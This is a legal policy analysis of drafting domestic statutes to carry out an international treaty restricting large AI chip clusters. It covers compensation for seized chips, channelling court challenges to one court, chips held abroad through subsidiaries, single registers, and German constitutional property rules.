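Supporters of a chip treaty could argue that AI hardware is also dangerous and that taxpayers should not have to pay owners to give it up. The trial court in *McCutchen* accepted a broader argument, that a government need not pay when it bans dangerous property to protect the public. But the Federal Circuit relied on the older ban, and no older law prohibited the firm from owning 64 H100s. Most of those chips were also doing harmless work.

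*McCutchen* is a weaker precedent than it was in 2021. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns under the statute, so the government had misread the ban that the Federal Circuit relied on.

Even if the government expects to win the argument that it owes owners nothing, it should not write that into the statute. Such a clause would withdraw the Tucker Act remedy, and courts could then grant injunctions. In the railway case, the government admitted that an injunction might be appropriate if the creditors could not use the Tucker Act. It is safer to move the chips first and then let owners sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where the government can argue that it owes them nothing.

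### Where the money comes from

If owners win or settle a Tucker Act case, the money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation, so Congress does not have to vote on each payment. Members of Congress had said they wanted a programme for turning disused railway lines into trails to cost little, but the Supreme Court held in *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990) that this was not enough to withdraw the Tucker Act remedy.

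Congress would have to appropriate money for the deposit in advance, because a deposit is not a judgment. Buying the chips of 2,000 firms like this one, at $1.4 million per firm, would cost $2.8 billion. A single data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price, excluding its building and power supply. The government would therefore save a lot by letting the largest sites keep running permitted work under monitoring. If the United States left the treaty and had to export or disable every covered cluster, the bill could be many times larger.

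The Judgment Fund also gives officials a reason to set deposits too low. A deposit comes out of the programme's own budget, but the fund pays any extra amount a court later awards, and the agency generally does not have to repay the fund. The deposit clause therefore adds legal costs when an estimate is more than 20 percent too low. For this to influence officials, Congress should make the agency pay those costs from its own budget.

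## Sending challenges to one court on a deadline

Paying owners removes their main ground for an injunction. The 64-chip firm could still argue that the rule defining covered clusters is unlawful, or that the national authority denied it a hearing. Congress cannot safely forbid such lawsuits, but it can decide which court hears them, how soon owners must file, and whether owners must give up their chips while the case is pending.

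### The fast track in the 1998 Act

The U.S. Congress gave chemical companies two special routes to court. Section 503 of the 1998 Act lets anyone "subject to a search" challenge the constitutionality of any part of the Act in a federal district court. Until the end of 2000, judges had to decide these cases before all other civil cases except those about imprisonment. Appeals went straight to the full appeals court instead of the usual three-judge panel.

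The second route, in section 501(a)(5), is for fines. A company has 30 days to petition the D.C. Circuit or the appeals court for any region where it resides or does business. If it misses the deadline, it cannot contest the fine when the government sues to collect.

Section 503 was less useful than it looks. The period for fast-track review began at enactment, so it ended about eight months after American chemical companies filed their first declarations. Only final orders could be appealed to the full court, so a dispute over a preliminary injunction went through the ordinary appeals process. A lender could not use section 503 because it covered only those subject to a search.

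The section also does not prevent the 94 US federal district courts from issuing conflicting orders. If the 64-chip firm sued in Texas and a competitor sued in Massachusetts, both judges would rule quickly, but one might block the programme and the other uphold it, and only the Supreme Court could settle the conflict.

Letting companies choose among appeals courts causes similar trouble when many of them challenge the same rule. In November 2021, the Labor Department told large employers to require COVID-19 vaccination or regular testing. Challengers filed petitions in all 12 regional appeals courts, and the Fifth Circuit suspended the rule the day after publication. A lottery, which federal law requires in such cases, then sent the petitions to the Sixth Circuit, which revived the rule in December. The Supreme Court suspended it again in January, 69 days after publication.

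### The parts of an exclusive-review clause

An exclusive-review clause sends all challenges of a given kind to one named court, usually with a deadline. Drafters have to settle seven points, and Congress has settled them differently in different laws.

| | Emergency Price Control Act, 1942 | Clean Air Act | TikTok statute, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A new Emergency Court of Appeals | D.C. Circuit for national rules, regional courts for local ones | D.C. Circuit |
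| Time limit | 60 days to protest to the agency, then 30 days to sue | 60 days | 165 days against the Act, 90 days against decisions under it |
| Claims covered | Price rules and orders, but not the Act itself | The agency's rules and other final actions | Any challenge to the Act or to decisions under it |
| Standard of review | Unlawful, arbitrary or capricious | Much the same | Not stated |
| Interim relief | Forbidden | Allowed | Not mentioned, so ordinary principles apply |
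| Appeal | Supreme Court, if it agrees to hear the case | Same | Same |
| Defence when sued or prosecuted | Barred | Barred if the defendant could have sued earlier | Not mentioned |

A dispute over which court should hear a challenge can itself cause delay, as happened under the Clean Air Act. In 2022, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to exempt dozens of small refineries from a renewable fuel requirement. Refineries sued in several regional courts, and the agency argued that the cases belonged in Washington. The Supreme Court agreed with the agency in *EPA v. Calumet Shreveport Refining* (2025), about three years after the refusals.

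A chip statute could avoid that argument by assigning cases according to the type of document. Challenges to a published rule would go to the D.C. Circuit, and challenges to an order addressed to a named owner would go to the local district court. This would also limit the caseload of the D.C. Circuit, which receives roughly a thousand new cases a year. If 2,000 firms each asked it to recount their chips, it would have little time to decide whether the rule was valid.

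The item in the last row of the table determines whether an owner can ignore the deadline, wait for the government to sue, and then challenge the rule. Some laws allow this. The U.S. Code's chemical safety provision, *Judicial review*, for example, gives challengers 60 days and gives the appeals courts exclusive jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement proceedings.

### Price controls and the Yakus case

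During the Second World War, Congress let a federal Price Administrator cap prices throughout the economy. Apart from the Supreme Court, only the Emergency Court of Appeals could consider whether a cap was valid. It could not suspend a cap while it considered a challenge. If it struck down a cap, the cap stayed in force for another 30 days, or until the Supreme Court had finished with the case.

Albert Yakus and other defendants in Massachusetts sold wholesale beef above the cap within eight days of its publication. They never filed a protest, and the 60 days had passed by the time prosecutors charged them. They offered evidence that the cap would force any wholesaler to sell at a loss, but the trial judge refused to hear it.

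In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three, holding that the law had given the defendants a reasonable opportunity to object. The Court reasoned that Congress could fear the effects of challenges starting in 85 district courts and continuing through 11 appeals courts while prices rose. The majority also accepted the ban on interim relief, because delay in controlling prices would do harm "beyond repair" and because the Administrator could suspend a cap himself.

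The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same clause in 1948 to a civil suit over the rent on one defendant's property. An exclusive-review clause can therefore cover individual orders as well as general rules.

*Yakus* is a helpful but imperfect precedent for a chip programme. The country was at war, and the price law did not force anyone to sell. A wholesaler who thought the cap was ruinous could stop selling beef while he challenged it, but the 64-chip firm would have to give up its servers even if it left the business. The majority also did not decide whether a defendant could argue that a rule was unconstitutional on its face, or whether a court could convict someone who was still diligently pursuing a challenge in the right court.

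Justice Wiley Rutledge, in dissent, accepted the single court and even the ban on interim relief, because prices were rising and the lid "had to go on, go on tight and stay tight". But he thought that Congress could not order a court to convict people under a rule without letting that court consider whether the rule was constitutional. He gave the example of a cap that set a lower price for merchants of one race or religion. A merchant who broke it would have to go to prison if he had missed the 60-day deadline for challenging it. Rutledge also objected to splitting a criminal trial in two, with the rule's validity decided in a separate proceeding mainly on written evidence.

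A chip statute can meet most of his objection without giving up much. The programme needs the servers by a particular date but can wait for convictions. Congress could therefore bar owners from challenging the rule in a suit to make them deliver their chips, but still let them challenge it in a criminal trial.

### The TikTok statute

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, the law would bar other companies from distributing or hosting the app in the United States. The judicial review clause, in Public Law 118–50 (2024), is only a few lines long.

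| Event | Date | Days after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| The law is enacted | April 24, 2024 | 0 |
| TikTok and ByteDance sue in the D.C. Circuit | May 7, 2024 | 13 |
| The D.C. Circuit upholds the law | December 6, 2024 | 226 |
| The companies ask the Supreme Court for an injunction | December 16, 2024 | 236 |
| The Supreme Court hears argument | January 10, 2025 | 261 |
| The Supreme Court upholds the law | January 17, 2025 | 268 |
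| The ban takes effect | January 19, 2025 | 270 |

The government won at both levels, and no court suspended the law. Its first attempt to restrict TikTok had come in 2020, when President Trump used emergency powers to ban transactions with the company. TikTok sued in Washington, and a group of its users sued in Pennsylvania. Federal courts blocked those restrictions before they took effect, as the Supreme Court recounts in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

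The review clause explains only part of the difference. It stopped users from opening a second case in another city, so the government had to win only once at each level. The legal basis was also different, because in 2020 the judges found that the President had exceeded his powers under an old statute, whereas in 2024 Congress had passed a law that named TikTok.

The clause did not make the D.C. Circuit especially fast, either. That court took 213 days from the first filing to its decision, although both sides had asked for a decision by early December. The Supreme Court needed only 32 days because it treated the companies' request for an injunction as a full appeal.

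### When the government does not enforce a law it has won

Before returning to office, Trump asked the Supreme Court to delay the TikTok ban, according to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case. The Court upheld the law two days before the deadline without specifically mentioning his request. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Congress Takes Aim At TikTok and Other Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications*, but Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly until a sale closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

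Judges can do little to make the executive enforce the law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, and it would probably treat a suit demanding more chip removals the same way. Putting duties directly on private companies helps somewhat. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for nearly four weeks after the president ordered a pause in enforcing the ban, because the law still exposed them to large fines. A chip statute could also require the authority to publish the number of overdue removals each month, so that Congress would learn of a lapse before China complained.

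Enforcement can be slow even when a president wants it. In July 2025, Trump gave Suirui, a Chinese company, 120 days to give up its interests in a business called Jupiter. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Justice Department sued in February 2026, about three months after the deadline, alleging that Suirui had not complied. The department said this was its first lawsuit to enforce such an order. A chip statute should require the authority to ask a judge for a delivery order within, say, seven days of a missed collection.

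### Claims that can escape the clause

Owners will look for claims that the clause does not cover. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The statute let the agency's director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it advisable. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the decision under ordinary administrative law but could still hear the employee's constitutional claims. It said that a law that kept such claims out of every court would raise a "serious constitutional question", so Congress would have to say so clearly if it intended that result. A chip statute should not try to bar constitutional claims and can instead send them to the D.C. Circuit along with the others, as the TikTok law did.

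*Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) began when the Federal Trade Commission challenged a merger by Axon, which makes police body cameras. By law, the case would go first to a judge inside the agency and only later to an appeals court. Axon immediately sued in a district court, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional because this judge was protected from being fired. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. Deciding which court could hear Axon's argument had taken more than three years.

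The 64-chip firm could make a similar claim about the treaty's technical body, for instance that Congress had given American government power to foreigners. But Axon won because the statute only implied that district courts lacked jurisdiction. An express clause covering challenges "on any ground" should keep structural claims in the D.C. Circuit, where the firm could raise them at the start.

The Supreme Court required even clearer wording in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted fax advertisements. The federal Hobbs Act gives appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of most Federal Communications Commission orders and allows 60 days to file, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025). Nobody had used that procedure to overturn the commission's interpretation of the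 fax law, so the lower courts treated the interpretation as binding when a chiropractic practice sued over the faxes.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that the Hobbs Act does not bind district courts to an agency's interpretation in civil enforcement cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025). Defendants may contest an agency's reading of the law if the statute does not say whether they can. The dissenters thought that the Hobbs Act already barred this for anyone who had skipped the earlier procedure. The National Law Review stresses the majority's concern for a party that might not have known about the agency's ruling until somebody applied it.

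A clause with only the words "exclusive jurisdiction" would therefore be nearly useless against an owner who waited. A chip statute also needs a sentence barring every other court from considering a rule's validity. The wartime price law had such a sentence for its price rules, and the Clean Air Act has a similar bar.

### Relief for everyone at once

If Congress left challenges in the district courts, one judge might still be able to stop the programme nationwide, although the limit on injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* makes this harder. In that case, judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State had each issued a nationwide injunction against the president's order restricting birthright citizenship.

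Lawyers quickly turned to class actions instead. Thirteen days after the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them. Chip owners would suit a class action because the authority's own register would list them and a challenge to the definition of a cluster would raise the same question for each. A trade association could also sue for its members. And because *CASA* left open whether courts can vacate agency rules, a judge might still set aside the cluster rule for everyone, or suspend it while the case was pending.

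Congress can restrict class actions. It already bars lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the operation of certain immigration laws, and the Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022). An exclusive-review clause would reduce the need for such restrictions, since only the D.C. Circuit could rule on the cluster definition.

But if only one court hears challenges and the D.C. Circuit vacates the rule on day 90, the government would have no favourable ruling elsewhere to rely on. The price law addressed this risk by keeping a rule in force until the Supreme Court had finished with the case. A milder version would require judges to leave the rule in place if the authority could correct the defect within 60 days.

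### Two timelines

The table compares two statutes. The first does not mention judicial review. The second sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, gives owners 30 days to file, sets a target of 60 more days for the court to decide, and provides that filing does not suspend the rule. In both cases, the authority publishes its main rule on the day the treaty takes effect, and several owners challenge it. Durations marked "assumed" are only illustrative.

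| Event | Silent statute | Single court, target pace | Single court, TikTok pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners file | Day 30 (assumed) | Day 30 (legal limit) | Day 30 (legal limit) |
| A judge protects the owners who sued | Day 60 (assumed) | No stay (assumed) | No stay (assumed) |
| First decision on the rule's validity | Day 210 (assumed) | Day 90 | Day 243 |
| Appeals court decides | Day 510 (assumed) | Not needed | Not needed |
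| Supreme Court decides | Day 875 (assumed) | Day 132 | Day 285 |
| Chips that must be in place by day 120 | All except those of the owners who sued | All | All |

Both single-court columns allow ten days to reach the Supreme Court and 32 days for its ruling, as in the TikTok case. Even at the target pace, litigation would end 12 days after the treaty's deadline. Courts have occasionally been faster, as when the Supreme Court ended Truman's steel seizure after 55 days, but drafters cannot count on that. The government meets the deadline in these examples because owners must comply while the case continues. If the D.C. Circuit suspended the whole rule, the single-court statute could leave the government worse off than the silent one, because an injunction under the silent statute might protect only the owners who sued.

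Under the silent statute, the 64-chip firm would have its injunction for 60 days before the deadline. If the order also lifted the standstill, the firm could complete three training runs above the limit for existing models. Other challenges might come years later. The usual limit for suing a federal agency is six years, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court no longer counts from the day the agency issues a rule. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 could challenge a rule from 2011 because the period began when the rule first harmed it. A company that bought its first large cluster in the treaty's fourth year could challenge an older rule on the same basis.

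Enacting the statute early would help most with challenges to the statute itself. A case as long as the TikTok case, which took 268 days, would fit within the 14 to 22 months that the chemical and nuclear agencies took to write their rules. Congress could start the 30-day period for constitutional challenges at enactment, although some challenges might be premature.

### Is this fair to owners?

Thirty days is a short time for a small business that has never sued anyone. The majority in *Yakus* listed earlier cases in which the Court had accepted limits as short as 10 days. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), prosecutors had charged a demolition company under an asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act then allowed only 30 days to challenge such a rule, and it barred the company from contesting the rule's validity. The Court let the company argue that the rule was not the kind of standard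 the bar covered, but Justice Lewis Powell doubted that the bar itself was constitutional. He thought it unrealistic to expect small contractors across the country to read the Federal Register, and he suggested that *Yakus* might apply only in wartime.

Personal notice would address much of this problem. The authority will have the address of every owner who declares, so it can write to each of them. The 30 days can then start when the letter arrives. Owners the authority has not yet found would keep the right to sue.

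Distance is another burden for small owners. The Emergency Court of Appeals sat in different parts of the country, and the D.C. Circuit could hear small owners by video. Several firms could share one petition, but the large ones might settle or leave out arguments that matter only to the small ones, so the court could appoint a lawyer to argue for owners with fewer than 100 chips.

Judges who must rule quickly may also make mistakes. In the TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court warned that the short time called for extra caution and that its analysis should be read narrowly. Owners should therefore be able to return to court if new facts emerge, as the wartime price law allowed.

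Secret evidence would be harder to reconcile with fairness, because an owner cannot answer evidence it has not seen. The government may rely on intelligence about hidden data centres, and one provision in the U.S. Code keeps certain information from the challenger as well as the public. Disputes about an owner's own chips should rarely need such evidence, and in the TikTok case both courts ruled without relying on the government's classified material.

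Owners will object most to losing their chips before anyone has decided whether the rule is lawful. The reply is that the government can return relocated chips and pay for lost use, but cannot recover a dangerous model that somebody trained during a stay. That reply does not work for destruction, so courts should keep the power to stop it. A clause could read:

> Only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit may hear a challenge to this Act or a rule under it, on any ground, including a constitutional one. Only the district court where the chips are located may hear a challenge to an order addressed to a named owner. A challenger must file within 30 days of receiving written notice of the Act, rule or order, or of learning of new grounds. The court shall decide within 60 days of filing. Filing does not suspend any duty. A court may suspend a duty only for a challenger who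 is likely to win, and only if the duty is to destroy chips or if neither money nor the return of the chips could repair the harm. A judgment setting aside a rule takes effect after 30 days or, if the United States has by then asked the Supreme Court to review the judgment, when that Court finishes with the case. In a challenge to an order, or a suit to make an owner declare or deliver chips, no court may consider the validity of this Act or of a rule if the owner had 30 days' written notice of the Act or rule. A defendant in a criminal or civil penalty case may contest the validity of either. This section does not affect claims for compensation.

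The clause gives up some uniformity. A court holding a jury trial in Ohio could rule the cluster definition invalid months after the D.C. Circuit had upheld it. The defendant would escape the penalty, but the government would not have to return the chips, and other owners would still have to deliver theirs.

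## Chips held abroad and by foreign subsidiaries

American companies also own chips in other countries, where US officials cannot enter a building or collect a server. Article V makes each state responsible for covered clusters "within their jurisdiction", but the draft agreement does not define the phrase. In their appendix, Scher and colleagues expect each country to locate the clusters "within its borders", which suggests that only territory matters. But Article I bans work on superintelligence within states' "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can extend beyond borders. If it does, both Japan and the United States might have to register a cluster in Osaka owned by an American company's subsidiary.

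### Four ways to hold chips abroad

If the host country has joined the treaty, it should register the chips in every case, because only its officials can go and count them. The table shows what the United States can do and who should register the chips if the host has not joined.

| Who holds the chips | Whom the US can order | What it can order | Register if the host has not joined |
|---|---|---|---|
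| A US citizen | The citizen | Declare the chips, stop using them, move them | United States |
| A US company's foreign branch | The company | The same | United States |
| A separately incorporated subsidiary | The US parent | Use its votes and directors to make the subsidiary comply | United States |
| A foreign company that rents them out remotely | The American customer | Report or stop its own training runs | None, unless the owner is from another member state |

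A citizen's legal duties can continue abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), an American living in France ignored orders to come home and testify. The Supreme Court upheld fines of $60,000, which the government could collect from his property in the United States. The government could similarly order an American researcher with 24 chips in Toronto to declare them.

A branch is part of the company, so an order to the company covers it. In *United States v. First National City Bank* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a New York bank freeze a customer's money at its branch in Montevideo.

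Chips owned by a foreign subsidiary are harder for a national law to reach because the subsidiary is a separate legal person. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) that a parent company does not own a subsidiary's property merely because it owns the shares, so a parent that can replace the subsidiary's directors still has no title to the subsidiary's servers.

A customer who rents chips remotely may not know their serial numbers and cannot move them, but does control what runs on them. Article IV requires a state to report large training runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, so the statute should make American customers report such runs wherever the chips are. Scher and colleagues note that people in non-member countries could still rent monitored chips inside member states. An American who rented chips in a non-member country would escape that monitoring,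 so Congress could ban Americans from renting more than 16 H100-equivalents there.

### Why the statute must expressly apply abroad

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), Australian investors had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia and sued over an alleged fraud at its Florida subsidiary. They lost because the securities law did not clearly cover foreign transactions. Judges apply the presumption even when a clash with foreign law is unlikely, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US courts retreat from applying major federal statutes to extraterritorial activity*. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd* explains that the presumption leaves Congress, not judges, to manage the risk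 of such clashes.

One general sentence about foreign reach may not extend every part of a chip statute abroad. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that parts of the racketeering law applied abroad, but that its clause on private lawsuits did not cover injuries suffered there. A chip statute should therefore state separately how far each duty, including declaration, standstill and delivery, applies abroad.

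Prosecutors have slightly more room to apply US law abroad. Clopton (2011) notes that in *United States v. Bowman* (1922) the Supreme Court seemed to exempt some criminal cases from the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States. The Court had not returned to the subject by the time Clopton wrote, so the exception is risky for drafters to rely on.

The 1998 Act expressly applies its central criminal prohibition, the ban on chemical weapons, to conduct outside the United States by "a national of the United States" (18 U.S.C. § 229(c)). The ban also covers attacks abroad on American nationals or US government property.

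Drafters could copy this for prohibited training, but it would not bring back chips held abroad, because Section 229 forbids people to own or use a weapon and does not order them to deliver one. Most of the rest of the Act applies only within the United States. The U.S. Congress imposed the reporting duty on persons "located in the United States" and authorized inspections only of places there. Section 502 lets the government serve court papers on a defendant anywhere, but another clause must create the duty that the court enforces.

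The word "national" also does not clearly cover companies. The Act borrows its definition from immigration law, which refers to citizenship and permanent allegiance. Congress listed American nationals and American business entities separately in section 103, so a company could argue that it is not a national. A chip statute should name both nationals and business entities.

The law should also state that the duties themselves apply abroad, rather than only giving courts "jurisdiction" over foreign conduct, as section 229(c) does. Within a month of *Morrison*, Congress restored the government's power to sue over some foreign securities frauds, but it worded the change as a grant of jurisdiction to the courts. Defendants argued that this wording had not changed what the law prohibited. A federal appeals court rejected that argument nine years later, in *SEC v. Scoville* (2019).

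### Borrowing an ownership test from sanctions law

Drafters of a chip statute mainly need the tests in sanctions laws for when a foreign company counts as American. Those laws can also give the President an independent power to freeze or seize property.

US sanctions on Cuba apply directly to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, covers any company, wherever organized, that US citizens, residents or companies own or control. *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1* notes that this wording does not specify whether indirect ownership counts. An American parent could therefore argue that it does not own a subsidiary it holds through a Dutch company.

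Section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 makes US parent companies liable for their foreign subsidiaries' violations of Iran sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Liability of parent companies for violations of sanctions by foreign subsidiaries* (2020) treats a parent as owning or controlling a company if it holds more than half the equity or a majority of the board seats, or controls the company by other means. President Barack Obama's order of October 2012 extended most of the Iran rules to foreign subsidiaries and made the US parent liable for their violations, according to Pillsbury's *US companies now can be liable for actions of subsidiaries*. Crowell & Moring's *Are You At Risk Under Dramatic Expansion of U.S. Sanctions* describes this as a reversal of long-standing American practice.

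Section 218 is the better model for chips because the government can enforce an order against a parent company in the United States. The parent also has to do more than warn its subsidiary. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Sanctions violations yield penalty for U.S. company* describes a subsidiary that sold weighing equipment from Italy to Iran through a distributor. The parent had told the subsidiary's manager that such sales were prohibited, but without an explanation or translation. The parent agreed to pay $60,764.

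Congress should not copy the exemption in section 218 for parent companies that sold the subsidiary or ended their business with it within 180 days. Those steps served the purpose of the sanctions because they ended American involvement in trade with Iran. But if a parent sold a subsidiary that held 1,000 chips, the chips would stay where they were and the United States would lose its only influence over them.

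### When the host country objects

A host country may see an American order as interference. In the Fruehauf case, an American trailer maker owned about two thirds of a French company that was building trailers for export to China. The US Treasury told the parent to stop the deal. The French company's minority directors went to court, and in 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. The judges feared that breaking the contract would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury dropped the matter because the parent was no longer in control. A court in a non-member country could protect a data centre in the same way.

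The European Union's blocking regulation of 1996 forbids European companies, including American-owned ones, to comply with certain foreign laws, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. Its list includes the US Cuba regulations and the 2012 US Iran law. The European Commission can permit a company to comply if refusing would seriously harm the company's interests or the EU's. The regulation would not cover a new US chip statute unless the EU added it to the list, so the US government should agree with European governments on the statute's reach before Congress votes.

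A host country can also stop hardware from leaving. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government gave itself power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. China responded by banning exports of certain products from Nexperia's operations in China. A country outside the treaty could similarly block the export of servers that an American parent company had ordered returned to the United States.

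The parent would then argue that it could not legally obey. American courts have been fairly sympathetic to this defence but do not accept it automatically. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company had not produced bank records because Swiss law forbade it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the company's case, since the company had tried in good faith to comply. But in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. District Court* (1987), the Court held that a French law against sending evidence abroad did not take away American judges' power to demand that evidence.

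A chip statute should allow the defence but prevent parents from arranging it. A company that wanted to keep its chips abroad could ask a friendly ministry to ban their export. A clause could read:

> A United States citizen or company that owns covered chips abroad, or controls an entity that does, shall declare them. If the chips are outside the territory of every Party, the citizen or company shall use all its lawful powers to keep them under the standstill and, within 60 days, to deliver them to a monitored facility in a Party's territory or have inspectors witness their destruction. It may not give up control of the chips or the entity until the chips are delivered or destroyed. It has a defence to non-delivery if local law forbids delivery, it sought permission, and it did not seek the ban. The chips must then stay switched off unless local law forbids that too. Control means holding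 more than half the equity or a majority of the board seats, or otherwise directing the entity, whether directly or through others. These duties apply outside the United States.

### The same 1,000 chips in two countries

Suppose an American parent owns 80 percent of a subsidiary with 1,000 H100s, and a local investor owns the other 20 percent. At the 2025 price, the chips are worth about $31 million, and they could finish a forbidden training run in about 12 days.

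If the subsidiary is in a member country, that country has its own duties under Article V and should collect the declaration and arrange monitoring or removal. The US authority needs only the parent's declaration, which it can pass on so that the host country can check its own register. A separate US order could conflict with the host country's. For example, the subsidiary could not obey both if the host country sent the servers to a local facility and the United States ordered them to Texas.

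If the host country has not joined the treaty, nobody there is bound by it, and an order to the American parent company may be the only legal way to control the chips. The parent declares the chips and tells the subsidiary to stop training and prepare the servers for shipment. If the host country then bans their export, the parent can refuse to send money and spare parts and can keep the chips switched off, as long as it still controls the subsidiary. If a local administrator takes over and uses the chips for forbidden training, the chips could complete seven training runs in 90 days.

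Article XII would let member states sabotage or seize the chips as a last resort if they had credible evidence of work on superintelligence. The parent company would therefore have a reason to move the chips early.

A non-member government could fairly complain that the United States was depriving it of computing power it had allowed a company to build, and it might become less willing to join the treaty. The clause reduces this problem by allowing delivery to any member country, perhaps a neighbour, where the subsidiary's customers could still use the chips remotely. That would not help a government that wanted control of the chips in an emergency.

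### One chip, one register

If two states each register the same 1,000 chips, inspectors will look for 2,000 and suspect that someone has hidden half of them. The worse error is for each state to leave the chips to the other, because then nobody monitors them. A domestic statute cannot prevent either mistake alone, so the treaty's annex needs a rule that every national statute repeats:

> Each covered chip appears in only one register. A chip in a Party's territory appears in that Party's register, whoever owns, controls or rents it. A chip outside the territory of every Party appears in the register of the Party whose citizen or company owns it. If there is no such Party, it appears in the register of the Party whose citizen or company ultimately controls the owner. If two Parties qualify, the Coalition Technical Body shall choose one within 7 days. Chips on a Party's military bases, in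 its embassies or aboard its government ships and aircraft always appear in that Party's register. A chip in transit stays in its old register until the receiving Party confirms its serial number.

Under this rule, Japan registers the chips in Osaka. If the subsidiary were in a non-member country and the parent held it through a Dutch company, the United States would register the chips, because ultimate control lies in the United States. The technical body would have to choose the registering country only in cases such as an equal joint venture between an American and a Japanese company.

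The exception for government ships is narrower than the definition in the 1998 Act, which counts private American vessels as part of the United States. If Congress copied that definition, the United States and Japan could both register an American-flagged floating data centre in Tokyo harbour.

### Who pays

When a member country takes chips on its own territory, it should pay for them under its own law. A subsidiary's American parent company might still sue the United States for promoting the treaty, but it would probably lose. In *Langenegger v. United States* (1985), the owners of a coffee plantation in El Salvador blamed American pressure for that country's land reform. The Federal Circuit held that ordinary diplomatic persuasion did not make the United States responsible for the seizure.

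The United States can be liable for a taking when another government restricts property at its request. In *Turney v. United States* (1953), the Army wanted to recover radar equipment that it had sold as surplus in the Philippines. The Philippine government banned the equipment's export at American request, and the Court of Claims held that the United States had taken the property.

If the United States orders a parent company to remove chips from a non-member country, the foreign subsidiary that owns them bears the loss and may have no constitutional claim. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by an Uzbek woman who said that local officials had demolished her cafeteria at the US embassy's request, because she had no substantial connection to the United States. The parent might not be able to claim either, because it does not own the chips. Without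 a clear route to compensation, the parent would have a stronger case for an injunction.

Congress should therefore let the parent claim the subsidiary's full loss in the Court of Federal Claims and require it to pass on the local investor's share. At the 2025 price, the parent would keep about $25 million and the investor would receive about $6 million. The award should be much smaller if the subsidiary keeps using the chips from a monitored facility.

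Owners should be able to claim only for losses caused by American orders. Section 103 of the 1998 Act does not expressly limit claims over international inspectors to inspections in the United States. If Congress copied it, a company in Osaka could argue that the United States owed it compensation because an inspector had switched off its servers.

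## Property guarantees in Germany and the United Kingdom

A US chip statute can leave out compensation because owners can sue for it under the Tucker Act. A German statute that let officials take chips without specifying compensation would be unconstitutional. A British statute would be valid even if it expressly ruled out compensation, though the government might later have to defend it before the European Court of Human Rights.

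Suppose the 64-chip firm leases its hall in Frankfurt or Slough, both centres of the European data-centre business.

### Why a German statute must fix the compensation

Article 14 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the country's constitution, guarantees property but leaves its content and limits to ordinary statutes. Paragraph 3 allows expropriation only for the public good, and only under a law that itself determines the nature and extent of compensation. German lawyers call this compensation requirement the linking clause, and it makes parliament consider the cost of taking property before it votes.

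The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) enforces the clause strictly. Its ruling in *BVerfGE 24, 367* (1968) concerned a Hamburg law that took land under dykes into public ownership after a disastrous flood. The court held that if an expropriation law's compensation rules do not meet the clause's requirements, the whole law is unconstitutional. The 64-chip firm could therefore challenge the power to take its chips by showing that the compensation rules are defective. If the German parliament copied the burden-of-proof rule in section 103 of the 1998 Act, the firm would have an obvious ground for that challenge.

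The dyke ruling also simplifies compensation, because it allows parliament to fix one price per square metre in the statute where plots of land do not differ much in value. H100s bought in the same year are probably more alike than plots of land, so a German statute could set a binding price for each model and year of purchase, which the US Congress cannot do. The price need not always equal full market value, because Article 14 requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's interests.

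The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 17. Dezember 2013* (2013), from a case about the Garzweiler opencast coal mine, require a statute authorising expropriation to specify the purpose of a taking, its conditions and the kinds of project it may serve. Permission to expropriate for any project "serving the public good" is too broad. A chip statute should therefore name the treaty, the size of cluster and the permitted uses of the chips after the state acquires them.

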